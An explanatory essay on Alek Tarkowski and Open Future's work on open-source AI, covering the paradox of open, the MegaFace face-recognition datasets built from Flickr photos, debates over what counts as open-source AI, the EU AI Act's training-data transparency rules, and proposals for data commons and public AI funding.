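# Alek Tarkowski on open-source AI, the commons and EU AI policy

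## Alek Tarkowski, Open Future and the ideas behind their work on AI

Alek Tarkowski is a Polish sociologist and digital-policy analyst. He is co-founder and director of strategy of Open Future, a European think tank for the digital commons, meaning knowledge, data and software that a community shares and helps to govern. He argues that developers should build AI models in the open and disclose what data went into them. He adds that open licences alone will not spread power over AI, and that Europe also needs shared datasets and public money. His main audience is European Union policymakers, whose AI Act is the world's first comprehensive law on AI.

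Tarkowski came to AI from copyright. He has worked for two decades in the open movement, a loose group of projects and campaigns that includes Wikipedia, free software and open-access publishing. In much of his writing on AI, he argues with that movement as one of its members.

### From Creative Commons to Open Future

In 2003, Tarkowski heard about Creative Commons at an Oxford Internet Institute summer school. The non-profit's standard licences let authors give the public advance permission to copy and reuse their work. A few months later, he recalls in *About me*, he and a friend, Justyna Hofmokl, wrote to its headquarters and offered to start a Polish chapter. He was writing a doctorate in the sociology of technology at the time, and says the chapter turned out to matter a lot more than the doctorate.

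The chapter dates from 2005. From 2008 to 2011 Tarkowski sat on the board of strategic advisers to Poland's prime minister, where he covered digital, knowledge and cultural policy. He also co-wrote the board's strategy report *Poland 2030*. In 2010 he co-founded Centrum Cyfrowe, a Warsaw organisation that combines research with advocacy for openness and internet users' rights, and he led it for ten years. He also helped found Communia, a European association for the public domain, and worked with it through the five-year fight over the EU's Copyright Directive.

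In 2020 he left Centrum Cyfrowe and set up Open Future with Paul Keller, who had also taken part in that fight. Open Future is a small foundation under Dutch law, and its *Transparency* page lists the two founders as its executive board. Most of its money comes from grants, including general support from the Open Society Foundations and €480,000 in 2025 from AI Collaborative for work on how investment decisions shape AI in the EU.

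Tarkowski sat on the board of Creative Commons from 2021 to 2024, according to EUScreen's *Alek Tarkowski (Open Future Foundation)*. Older biographies, including his own page, still list him as a board member, but EUScreen's is later and fuller. His current outside post is on the board of Wikimedia Europe, which represents the Wikipedia movement in EU policy debates. Its general assembly elected him in 2025, and he serves as secretary, according to Open Future's *Alek Tarkowski joins the Board of Wikimedia Europe* (2025). His term runs to 2027.

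### The Paradox of Open

Open Future introduced itself in March 2021 with the essay *The Paradox of Open*. In it, Keller and Tarkowski (2021) looked back on almost twenty years in the movement and concluded that it had misjudged who would benefit.

When the movement began, publishers and entertainment companies used exclusive rights to control access to information. Giving work away under a free licence challenged them directly. Then a few online platforms took over as the main intermediaries. An open licence lets anyone use a resource for nearly any purpose, but a company with more computers, engineers and users can do more with it than a school or a library can. In the full text, which Open Future hosts as a visual essay, the authors call openness "both a challenge to and an enabler of concentrations of power". They wanted to keep openness, but they also wanted the movement to "harden"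 its core concepts against abuse and Europe to pay for public alternatives to the platforms.

Keller and Tarkowski base this argument on experience, pointing to successes such as Wikipedia and OpenStreetMap, where many people build one resource, and open-access publishing, which funders can require. They do not measure who gained how much from open resources, so a reader could accept every example and still think that small users ended up better off than they would otherwise have been. In *Our Approach*, a later statement of method, Open Future describes the paradox as an initial hypothesis but says its own work has since produced more evidence for it.

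The legal scholar James Boyle answered the essay in *Misunderestimating openness*, which Open Future published. He begins with a parody in which a reformer notices that freedom of the press mostly served people who owned a press, and so proposes a "Speech 2.0" with "free-ish" speech. Boyle calls the essay important, but the parody exposes a real weakness in it. The powerful get more out of almost any freedom, and that alone doesn't show that the freedom is at fault. To justify new rules on the basis of the paradox, Tarkowski needed a case where openness had done identifiable harm.

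### Photographs and face recognition

In April 2021, Tarkowski and his colleague Francesco Vogelezang launched a project on the use of openly licensed photographs to train face-recognition systems. They explicitly tied the project to the paradox in Open Future's *AI_Commons* (2021). Tarkowski and Zuzanna Warso, Open Future's director of research, published the findings and reconstructed the history in *AI_Commons* (2023).

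By 2014 the photo-sharing site Flickr held almost 400 million pictures under Creative Commons licences. That year a team from Snapchat and Yahoo Labs, with colleagues at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and at In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, took about a quarter of them and released the collection as YFCC100M, a dataset for computer vision. Others made smaller datasets from it. The best known is MegaFace, which the artist and researcher Adam Harvey brought to public attention in 2019. *MegaFace*, a page on Harvey's site Exposing.ai, counts 4,753,320 faces of 672,057 identities, from about 3.3 million photos by 48,383 Flickr users. Tarkowski and Warso write that models trained on such datasets were used in hundreds of projects, including surveillance and military ones.

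Someone photographs a friend and uploads the picture under a Creative Commons licence. The licence covers the photographer's copyright but gives no permission on behalf of the friend, who may not know the picture is online. A research team then copies the picture into a dataset, a second team extracts the face, and a company trains a model on it, all without having to ask the friend.

Tarkowski and Warso call this a "governance vacuum". When a participant at a workshop in San Francisco asked who had dropped the ball, the answer was "Everyone did." In their survey, people who share photos openly were also unsure whether responsibility lay with photographers, the people in the pictures, the hosting platforms, Creative Commons or whoever used the photos.

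The two authors are less consistent about whether anyone broke the licences. They first write that the case seemed to involve no violation, but later report Harvey's finding that dataset makers failed to credit photographers and disregarded limits on commercial use. Exposing.ai adds that most of the MegaFace photos were not licensed for commercial use. Some of the experts the authors interviewed thought this hardly mattered, because fair use in the United States, or the text and data mining exception in Europe, might allow the copying whatever the licence terms. If those experts are right, the licence is even weaker than Tarkowski's argument requires, because it may not bind the company, in addition to failing to protect the person in the picture.

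The MegaFace case establishes a harm to privacy and a failure of consent, but it provides much weaker evidence for the part of the paradox that concerns power. Anyone could download MegaFace, including university groups and companies, and Tarkowski and Warso do not trace which firms grew stronger because of it.

### From licences to governance

The case changed what Tarkowski asked for. In a 2022 interview for episode 2 of the Open Source Initiative's podcast *Deep Dive: AI*, he called the open licence a basic but extremely functional tool. He then said that the debate about AI "shows the limits of just saying open it up". Much of the software underneath AI systems was already open, but this had not made their decisions easier to inspect or prevented harm.

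He and Warso propose instead to treat copyright as a minimum and build on it. They borrow the term "Open Access commons" from the researcher Balázs Bodó for a pool of material with no rules beyond a minimal licence. For AI training data they want a stronger commons, with more specific conditions of access, that also draws on privacy law, research ethics and community norms. The tools they discuss include ways to track reuse and to let people opt out. They concede that these work badly once a dataset has been released. The makers of the MegaFace and DukeMTMC datasets withdrew them, but copies and derivatives remained a problem. So they put more weight on building new datasets properly than on policing old ones, and they want the new ones to be openly accessible so that AI research isn't limited to large corporations.

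Tarkowski and Warso report a "strong consensus" for stronger governance among the people they consulted. This carries some weight because the experts they thank include veterans of open licensing, who might have been expected to resist, but those consulted were invited. In Open Future's *Paradox of Open Redux* (2023), Tarkowski and Keller admit that open activists are divided over whether to address imbalances of power at all. They propose a layered approach that keeps the ordinary open licence for things like public, non-personal data and applies stricter rules where that licence isn't enough. Each added rule is a burden, though, and it may be harder on a small user with no legal department than on a platform.

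### What there is to open in an AI model

It is fairly clear what a person shares with a photograph or an encyclopedia article, but an AI model has several parts, and a developer can release some and keep the rest.

The *architecture* is the design of the network, including what kinds of layers it has, how many, and how they connect. The *weights*, also called parameters, are the numbers inside that design, often billions of them. Training adjusts these numbers until the model does its task well, so the weights hold what the model has learned. The *code* consists of the programs that prepare the data and run the training, and the much shorter programs that run the finished model. The *training data* is the text, images or other material the model learned from.

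Someone who has a model's weights, its architecture and the code for running it can operate the model on their own machines and adapt it with further training. This gives them much more freedom than a model available only through a company's website. But people can't read weights as they can read a program's source code, so an outsider can't tell from them whose photographs or books the developer used. Without the data and the training code, nobody can rebuild the model from scratch or check the developer's account of how it was made.

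*Open weights* means only that people can download the trained parameters. The developer may withhold the data and the code, and may attach a licence that forbids certain users or uses. *Open-source AI* is a stricter term, based on the idea from software that anyone may use, study, modify and share the system. People disagree about how much of the training data a developer must disclose for a system to qualify. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024, but it did not settle the dispute. Policy writers often blur the two terms. One brief that Open Future discusses on its AI page defines open foundation models simply as "models with widely available weights".

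Tarkowski thinks the data matters most, and the Flickr case helps to explain why. People could find out they were in MegaFace only because the dataset was public. If a company had kept the same pictures on its own servers and released only model weights, Harvey would have had nothing to search.

### The EU AI Act in outline

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and sorts uses of AI by risk. The European Commission describes four levels:

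- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images to build face-recognition databases. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, applies from December 2026.
- **High risk.** Systems that screen job applicants, mark exams or assess asylum claims are legal, but their providers must manage risks, keep logs and allow for human oversight. An amending law of July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as toys and lifts.
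- **Transparency risk.** Chatbots must make clear that they are machines, and certain generated content needs a label.
- **Minimal risk.** Spam filters, video games and most other systems face no new rules.

The ban on scraping concerns the practice that Tarkowski and Warso studied, but it might not have applied to MegaFace, because its makers used a collection that others had selected by licence.

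Rules based on use fit awkwardly with large language models, since the same model can draft a poem or rank job applicants. When Tarkowski explained the draft Act in his 2022 interview, he spoke only of forbidden and high-risk uses. The final law adds separate duties for providers of *general-purpose AI models*, which can do many different tasks. Under *Article 53*, as published by the European Commission, they must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training. The copyright policy must respect the opt-outs that rights holders can declare under the Copyright Directive, which Tarkowski had spent five years working on. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing *systemic risk*, must also assess and reduce those risks. The duties have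 applied since August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

Open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties, which gives companies a legal incentive to describe their models as "open."

### Who wrote what

Tarkowski rarely publishes academic work alone, so readers have to piece together his views on AI from several kinds of text. Opinion pieces under his name are the best guide to his own thinking. Readers can check his claims about the wording of a licence or statute against the original, but his predictions about how openness will affect markets or safety are only as reliable as the evidence he cites. The essays with Keller express a joint view, and it is unclear which of them contributed a given idea.

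Case studies such as *AI_Commons* can establish what happened in one instance and reveal unexpected problems, but they can't show how common those problems are. White papers go further into design, describing what a shared dataset or a public AI programme would contain, who would run it and who would pay for it. Open Future writes some of them with outside funding for the purpose, such as the €35,000 it received from the Bertelsmann Foundation in 2024 for a paper on public AI infrastructure. Such a grant doesn't discredit a proposal, but the proposal is still only a plan, and support for it at workshops doesn't show whether it would work.

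Joint position papers call for the most care, because they show what a coalition could agree to ask for, and any one participant might have wanted more or less. For instance, Open Future and the Mozilla Foundation together drafted a blueprint for the training-data summary that the AI Act requires, and Mozilla also gave Open Future $50,000 for work on those provisions.

Keller is Open Future's director of policy and a research fellow at the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law. Warso holds a doctorate in international law and has a background in human rights. Both have written on the AI Act and on training data, often in agreement with Tarkowski, but the articles they sign without him, including the legal arguments, are their own work. Open Future's unsigned statements belong to the organisation rather than to him.

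## What counts as open: Llama 2, the EU AI Act and training data

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, a large language model, and described it as "open source, available for free and for commercial use." EU legislators were then deciding what the AI Act would require of open-source models, so the label could bring lighter legal obligations as well as good publicity. A month later, in Open Future's *The Mirage of Open-Source AI* (2023), Tarkowski examined Meta's terms and concluded that they did not justify the label.

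### The Llama 2 licence

Most of the licence resembles an ordinary open-source licence and gives free permission to use, copy, modify and distribute the model. Meta added an acceptable use policy that forbids, among other things, unlawful activity, uses that risk death or injury, and deliberate deception. In this respect the licence is like a responsible AI licence (RAIL), which allows sharing and modification but prohibits listed harmful uses.

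Two further clauses protect Meta's business. One forbids using the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model. The other denies the licence to companies that had more than 700 million users when Llama 2 came out, which meant Meta's largest competitors.

Tarkowski accepts that the use restrictions also fail the existing open-source standard, but he blames the two anti-competitive clauses for the breach. He sees the use restrictions as an honest attempt to combine open release with ethics, and thinks a revised standard might include them. In 2023, researchers often trained an open model further on text from a stronger one, a method popularized by Stanford's Alpaca project. Meta's ban on improving other models meant they could do this only within the Llama family, so Meta would gain from outside research while preventing its rivals from doing the same.

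He is more ambivalent about the 700-million-user clause. A cap on the largest companies is one possible answer to the paradox of open, and he would like smaller organisations to use such caps to protect shared resources. He objects to this one because it protects a company that is itself very large. He also admits that many open-source advocates would reject any such cap because they want licences to apply equally to all users.

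Tarkowski judges Llama 2 by the existing standard but ranks its faults by the standard he would like to see. Under the existing standard, a ban on harmful uses disqualifies a licence just as a ban on competitors does. If a new standard allowed some restrictions, someone would have to decide which ones serve the public and which serve the licensor, and he doesn't say who.

Meta's technical paper covers training methods and safety tests at length but describes the data only as "a new mix of publicly available data." The paper on the first Llama had listed its sources. Tarkowski inferred that Meta had come to see its data as a liability, which is plausible but unproven. He did not consider the omission a breach of the open-source standard, because that standard had never covered data, but he wanted a new standard to require information about it. Mozilla had proposed requiring developers to release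 the data openly. He thought this might be too strict, since copyright exceptions let developers train on material that is not openly licensed.

### A baseline for every model

Open Future had already joined Creative Commons, GitHub, Hugging Face and the research groups EleutherAI and LAION in a coalition on how the law should treat open developers. The July 2023 position paper they signed, EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, objected to a European Parliament draft that placed the same duties on every provider of a "foundation model," a term the final Act replaced with "general-purpose AI model."

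Some of those duties were suited to a company with staff and a finished product. A quality management system needs people who know the law, and a volunteer project has none. The draft also required providers to keep documentation for ten years. It was unclear who would do this for EleutherAI, which had spent nearly three years as a volunteer group without being a legal entity.

The coalition proposed two levels of regulation. All foundation models on the market, including open ones, would have to meet baseline requirements for transparency, data governance, technical documentation and risk assessment. Stricter requirements would apply only to models that a company deploys commercially or that pass a threshold set by the AI Office. Several signatories build or host open models and so had an interest in light rules, which makes their acceptance of a baseline more significant.

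They also gave a good example of what open data makes possible. Users of the Lensa app found that it turned photos of women into sexualised portraits. Lensa used Stable Diffusion, an image model trained on LAION's public dataset. A reporter searched that dataset and found images that encouraged the behaviour.

### The Act's definition and his objection to it

By March 2024 the Act was nearly final, and Tarkowski was disappointed. As he explains in Open Future's *AI Act fails to set meaningful dataset transparency standards* (2024), the Act treats a general-purpose model as open source if it meets two conditions. The licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider must publish the weights, the architecture and information on usage, but neither condition mentions training data. A recital adds that such models "should be considered to ensure high levels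 of transparency and openness."

He cites a draft, and the final Act uses different numbers:

| Draft | Final Act | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Recital 60i | Recital 102 | Open-source licences and open models |
| Recital 60i+1 | Recital 103 | Open-source components |
| Recital 57e | Recital 89 | Encouragement to publish model cards and data sheets |
| Article 52 | Article 50 | Disclosure duties for chatbots and generated content |
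| Article 52c | Article 53 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| Article 52e | Article 56 | Codes of practice |
| Annex IXa | Annex XI | Contents of the technical documentation |

The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to record where their data came from and how they selected and cleaned it. But they give this record to the AI Office on request, the public doesn't see it, and open models are exempt. Tarkowski concludes that the law gives developers no incentive to release their datasets. He thinks legislators trusted open developers to follow a norm of disclosure that did not exist. Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral's models had all come out with barely any information about their data.

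Tarkowski found a requirement for proper datasheets only in the rules for high-risk systems, in Article 11 and Annex IV. He describes these datasheets as public, but under Article 11 the documentation goes to national authorities and the bodies that assess products, so the Act is weaker on this point than he thought.

Article 53 requires a public summary of training content, even for open models. Tarkowski's essay mentions the Act's copyright-related provisions only briefly, refers readers to an opinion in which Keller analysed them, and leaves open whether they will yield as much information as a good datasheet. His claim that the Act contains no "meaningful obligations" on training data was premature because nobody yet knew what the summary would have to contain.

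### What the exemption is worth

Osborne (2025), in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, a guide for the Linux Foundation's European arm, sets out the final position. The provider of an open general-purpose model escapes three duties:

- technical documentation for the authorities (Article 53(1)(a));
- information for companies that build on the model (Article 53(1)(b));
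- appointing a representative in the EU, if the provider is based outside it (Article 54).

The provider must still adopt a copyright policy (Article 53(1)(c)) and publish the training-data summary (Article 53(1)(d)). A provider that charges for the model loses the exemption, but putting the model in a public repository does not count as charging.

The exemption also ends if the model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes that it does once training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. The provider must then meet all the duties above and those of Article 55, which are to test the model, including with adversarial attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from intruders.

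On one point, the Act gave open developers more than Open Future and its allies had asked for in their 2023 paper. The coalition had accepted technical documentation as part of the baseline for everyone, but the Act exempts open models from it.

Others think the exemption is too narrow. Kazeeva (2026), in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, calls the Act's exemptions "very limited in scope" and argues that the law discourages people from contributing to open-source projects in Europe. The point about scope is hard to dispute for finished AI systems, which Article 2(12) covers. The article exempts open-source systems unless they are prohibited, high-risk or subject to the transparency rules, and as Osborne notes, the remaining systems have no duties anyway. Open-source models do get some relief, though it is modest.

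Kazeeva and Tarkowski can both be right, because she is mostly concerned with how little the exemption gives and he with how little openness it requires. She also shares his worry about labels, and says the lack of a precise definition encourages "openish" systems. But if the Act made data disclosure a condition of the exemption, as Tarkowski's argument suggests it should, fewer developers would qualify, a drawback he does not consider.

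### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative released its definition in late October 2024, and Keller and Tarkowski assessed it within days in Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024). To comply, a developer has to supply "data information," which has three parts. The first fully describes all the training data, including data the developer can't share, and how it was obtained, selected and processed. The second lists the publicly available data and where to find it, and the third lists data people can get from third parties, for a fee if necessary.

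The developer doesn't have to release the data itself. Model developers in the Initiative's working group said they did not need the original data to modify a model. The Initiative added that developers cannot share many datasets because of privacy and other concerns, and that a stricter rule would exclude systems that are otherwise shareable.

Keller and Tarkowski think this was probably the pragmatic choice. Openly licensed material is too scarce and too uniform to train large models, so almost all open projects depend on text scraped from the web. Keller and Tarkowski value the definition most for what it excludes. They take Meta's public rejection of the definition as a sign that it already puts pressure on companies that misuse the term.

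They have two main complaints about the definition. It is all or nothing, whereas the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework has three tiers and requires open data only at the top. They also dislike the name. They argue that training data is the closest thing an AI system has to source code, so "open source" should mean systems with open data, and systems that merely meet the definition should have a name closer to "open weights." Tarkowski was more cautious in 2023, when he doubted whether a standard should require open data at all. The new position denies the most prestigious label to developers who can't share their data, but it doesn't shut them out.

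Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that defends free software, was much harsher. Kühn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, objected that the public can't reproduce how developers built a system without its training data. He said the Initiative refused to write a definition that no existing system could meet, and so approved what the first companies in the field were already doing. Industry had used free software widely for at least twelve years before anyone published the original open-source definition. He wanted the Initiative to issue recommendations and to consult the novelists, painters and musicians whose work ends up in training sets. But he was not certain that open data is the only way to respect users' rights, and he expected a good answer to take at least a decade.

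Much of the disagreement is about the purpose of openness. The Initiative has a strong case if the purpose is to let people adapt a model, since they can train it further without the original data. But a description of the data is often not enough for outsiders to find out why a model behaves as it does. It would have been enough in the Lensa case, though only because the dataset it identified was public.

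### One model judged three ways

Suppose a company releases a mid-sized language model for free under a standard open-source licence, with its weights, architecture and instructions for use. Training the model took less computation than the systemic-risk threshold. The company says only that the training data came from a diverse mix of public and licensed sources.

Under the AI Act this model is open source, so the company can skip the technical documentation and the information for other developers. But it breaches Article 53(1)(d), because one vague sentence doesn't count as a training-data summary. It still keeps the exemption, because publishing that summary isn't one of the conditions.

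The model fails the Open Source AI Definition, which requires far more information about the training data. In 2023 Tarkowski would have let the company use the label because its licence raised no problems, but he would have criticised the company for disclosing so little about the data. By November 2024 he and Keller regarded data information as the minimum for any system that is open "in a meaningful way," so the model would fail their standard too.

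If the company then published its training code and a full description of the data, but not the data itself, it could meet both the Act and the Definition. Keller and Tarkowski would still prefer another name for the result and keep "open source" for a version with openly licensed data.

### What companies have disclosed since 2025

The Commission published its guidelines on the scope of the model rules on 18 July 2025 and the template for the summary six days later. Open Future and Mozilla had proposed a blueprint for the template. Warso, Keller and Maximilian Gahntz of the Mozilla Foundation wrote it; Tarkowski was not an author. Warso compared the blueprint with the final template in Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025). The Commission had adopted the blueprint's categories of data and covered all stages of training, but it accepted general descriptions of how developers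 filter their data and broad ranges instead of exact figures.

Under the blueprint, companies would list the top 5 per cent of the domains they scraped, or 100,000 of them, separately for text, images and video. Under the template, they list the top 10 per cent by size of content, "in a representative manner across all modalities." Warso points out that a company could read this as a single list, in which text-heavy sites might crowd out those that supplied the images.

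At first, the large companies disclosed little about their training data. Warso and Keller reported in Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (December 2025) that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released new models with only a short passage about data, although all three had signed the EU's code of practice. Small developers did better. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) describe their assessment of the first five summaries, mostly from open-source projects. Four passed, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss model Apertus, and Microsoft's Phi failed. Gahntz had helped to write the blueprint and Mozilla supported the research, so the assessors were not neutral about how much companies should disclose, but they publish their grades and notes for each model.

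Many more summaries appeared as enforcement approached. On 7 August 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gave most of them a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The lab, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, found that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template calls for them. Many providers cited Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version, so publishers could not check whether their pages were included.

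The lab's running tracker, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80 summaries, with 46 models still lacking one that the lab thinks they need:

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias 1.0 | A | A+ |
| Apertus | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | B+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| GPT-OSS | no summary found | no summary found |

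These grades support Tarkowski's main objection to the Act's definition. DeepSeek-V4 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS have downloadable weights but get lower grades than some closed models. But Apertus and SmolLM show that some open developers follow a norm of disclosure, which he had said did not exist in 2024. His verdict on the Act's obligations also now looks too harsh, because the Act has produced dozens of public documents that companies had shown no sign of volunteering, even if most of them give little detail.

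Better summaries might not achieve everything he hopes for either. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that knowing what is in a dataset won't bring accountability while the practices and reasons that shaped the system stay hidden. Warso and Keller themselves suspect that complete summaries would show all the large developers using nearly the same public web data. That would be useful to know, but it would not tell a particular person whether their own posts were in that data.

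The Commission made its first formal requests for information to AI companies on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the regulators asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, and approached developers that had not published a summary or had ignored informal questions. A company that ignores a formal request can receive a second one and then a fine. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) puts the maximum fine for breaching the model rules themselves at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

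The Digital Omnibus, the amending law of July 2026, has not delayed any of this. It does postpone the high-risk rules, including the datasheets that Tarkowski had singled out as the Act's strongest requirement on data. But those datasheets go to the authorities rather than the public, so the summary is the only account of training data that the Act requires anyone to publish.

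## Data commons and public AI: the proposals and their support

Outsiders can learn from a training-data summary what data a company used, but to train their own model they need data they can lawfully use, powerful computers and money. Tarkowski's proposals since 2024 deal with how to supply these, starting with the data.

### How a data commons would work

Tarkowski and Warso (2024), in *Commons-based data set governance for AI*, start from two problems: researchers and small developers lack good data, and companies exploit data that people share openly. Releasing more data would ease the shortage but could make the exploitation worse. In a data commons, an institution and a community look after a dataset together and decide who may use it and how.

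Some datasets can stay fully open, including Wikipedia and Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of donated voice recordings. Others need controlled access, where users apply and a steward can set conditions. Researchers who want Finnish health records, for example, apply to a state authority called Findata and work with the data in aggregated form inside its secure system.

Tarkowski and Warso set out six principles:

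1. **Share as much as possible, with necessary restrictions.** The steward weighs the benefits and harms of openness before choosing a licence or a gate.
2. **Document the data.** This applies to every dataset, however restricted. EleutherAI's datasheet for the Pile, an 825-gibibyte text collection, is their model.
3. **Respect the decisions of data subjects and creators.** People should have a say in whether their data or work goes into training, though the law allows some research without consent.
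4. **Protect the commons.** Workers and contributors get fair treatment, and companies that profit give something back.
5. **Ensure quality.** Stewards look for bias and illegal material, and keep machine-made text apart from human writing.
6. **Establish a trusted institution and involve the community.** The institution manages access and enforces the terms, and the community takes part in decisions.

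One of their examples is Te Hiku Media, a Māori non-profit that collected donated voice recordings and used them to build a language model for educational apps. The organisation looks after the recordings and wrote its own licence, which combines sharing with communal control. Outside developers have to accept the community's terms and can't treat the recordings as ordinary open data.

The duty to give back is the hardest to enforce. A "share alike" licence requires anyone who adapts a work to release the result on the same terms. Training turns works into model weights, and Tarkowski and Warso accept that this requirement may not cover the weights. They point to Wikimedia Enterprise, which charges large commercial users for a convenient feed of Wikipedia's content. But the content remains free, so a company can still scrape it without paying.

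Their examples show that people can manage shared data well in several ways, but not that the six principles are why the data is managed well, since Wikipedia and UK Biobank, which gives health researchers access to biomedical data, were running long before anyone wrote the principles down.

### The Paris workshop

In October 2024, Open Future and the Open Source Initiative gathered about twenty experts in Paris for two days, with a grant from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation. Tarkowski wrote up the results as sole author in *Data Governance in Open Source AI* (2025) and credits the participants with helping to design the paper.

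Tarkowski asks open-source developers to make two shifts. The first is from open data to data commons. He argues that restrictions can lead holders to share data they would otherwise keep to themselves, whereas open-data advocates have tended to see any restriction as a failure. The second is to look beyond developers and dataset makers to the libraries, archives, rights holders and communities that hold the material. He complains that language-model developers "treat everything as data that can be turned into tokens," while the people who hold it have purposes of their own.

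The paper names six areas for work:

- **Data preparation** covers records of where data came from and the removal of personal details.
- **Preference signals and licensing** would let people state which uses they accept, in more detail than today's robots.txt files, which tell web crawlers what to avoid.
- **Data stewards** would maintain datasets and broker access.
- **Environmental sustainability** includes sharing one crawl of the web so that fewer companies run their own. Tarkowski admits that the participants discussed few solutions here.
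- **Reciprocity and compensation** might involve levies or compulsory licences with payment, with exceptions for non-profits and research.
- **Policy** includes public procurement of open datasets and stronger transparency rules.

The workshop could identify practical obstacles because its participants included people who run datasets, such as Common Crawl's, and people who train models on them. It can't show how widely others share their views. Of the seventeen people Tarkowski thanks by name, none is listed as working for a large AI company or a publisher, so the workshop is little evidence of whether such companies would pay or publishers would supply data. Tarkowski says the workshop aimed to find specific solutions and was not a complete survey.

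Researchers have proposed data trusts, data cooperatives and similar bodies for years, but Tarkowski writes that few have worked in practice and "even fewer have scaled successfully." He also reports that if communities restrict their data to stop companies from taking it, the shared pool shrinks, and everyone, including those communities, may end up with less open-source AI. He proposes looking for mechanisms as simple and standard as the open licence. But open licences spread partly because users never had to ask permission, and controls on access remove that advantage.

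Tarkowski's claim that there is a general retreat from sharing is less well supported. His main evidence is a study by the Data Provenance Initiative, which found many more websites blocking AI crawlers. He calls this representative of a broader trend, but a newspaper that blocks a crawler may never have meant to share its articles.

### Public AI

Data alone doesn't produce a model, and in a white paper he co-wrote in May 2025, Tarkowski extended the argument to computers and models. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the paper, and its project manager Felix Sieker was the lead author. Lea Gimpel of the Digital Public Goods Alliance and Cailean Osborne of the Oxford Internet Institute also contributed.

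Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Public AI*, define public AI by three characteristics. *Public attributes* mean that people can access the components, through open licences or common standards. *Public functions* mean that the system serves a public goal, such as education or support for a neglected language. *Public control* means that the public oversees, funds or runs the system. They treat some form of public control as the minimum, though the state doesn't have to own the system. An open model that nobody uses for a public purpose therefore doesn't meet the definition, nor does a useful service that a company controls.

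Few systems fully meet this test, so the authors use a "gradient of publicness" with six levels:

| Level | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A component that a company shares openly | PyTorch, Meta's software for building models |
| 2 | A commercial platform with a public purpose | Hugging Face |
| 3 | Public computers | The EU's AI factories |
| 4 | Publicly provided data or tools | Common Voice |
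| 5 | A complete open system trained on commercial computers | OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI |
| 6 | A complete open system trained on public computers | Alia, from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center |

The gradient helps a funder see what a project lacks, but it is less precise than it looks, because a project's level can apparently change with each training run. The authors put OLMo on level 5 because it was trained on Google's computers, yet they also report that an OLMo model released in 2024 used LUMI, a supercomputer in the EU's public network.

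They then propose three routes to public AI:

- **Compute.** Governments would give fully open projects and universities time on public supercomputers, and coordinate their programmes across borders. The authors expect most such efforts to end up in the middle of the gradient, because private partners will provide part of the money or equipment.
- **Data.** Public bodies would build high-quality open datasets, and data commons would handle sensitive material.
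- **Models.** Governments would pay for at least one "capstone" model, permanently open and close to the best commercial systems, along with smaller models for particular languages and fields.

Someone would have to coordinate all this. The authors mention proposals for a BBC, a CERN or an Airbus for AI, but they don't choose between them.

### What the 2026 brief asks of the EU

The European version followed in January 2026, with a launch at the European Parliament. Open Future's publications list credits it to Tarkowski alone, but the title page also names Sieker. Tarkowski and Sieker (2026), in *European Public AI*, mostly ask the EU to attach conditions to money it has already promised:

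| EU programme | Sum | What Tarkowski and Sieker say |
|---|---|---|
| InvestAI | €50 billion of public money, to attract €150 billion more | It needs a clear public purpose |
| AI gigafactories, within InvestAI | €20 billion for up to five sites | They should serve many users and give priority to public AI |
| Apply AI | More than €1 billion | Without rules on access and control, it may mainly subsidise private firms |
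| OpenEuroLLM | Nearly €40 million over three years | A useful first step, but national and EU efforts so far are insufficient |
| Common European data spaces | €336 million from 2021 to 2024 | They have not solved the shortage of training data |

Their most ambitious request is for the Frontier AI Initiative, the Commission's plan for advanced European models, to produce a family of state-of-the-art public models under open-source terms, with open training data "wherever possible" and full documentation.

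They also want the Commission to confirm that the EU's copyright exceptions cover AI training, and to let research organisations share the datasets they derive under the research exception. A study of eight European projects, listed by Open Future, supports the request, as it found that copyright rules hinder open-source AI. But rights holders can't opt out of the research exception, so sharing those datasets more widely would give creators less say over their work, although respect for their decisions is one of the 2024 principles. Tarkowski and Warso allowed for research in those principles, but neither paper specifies how far that allowance should extend.

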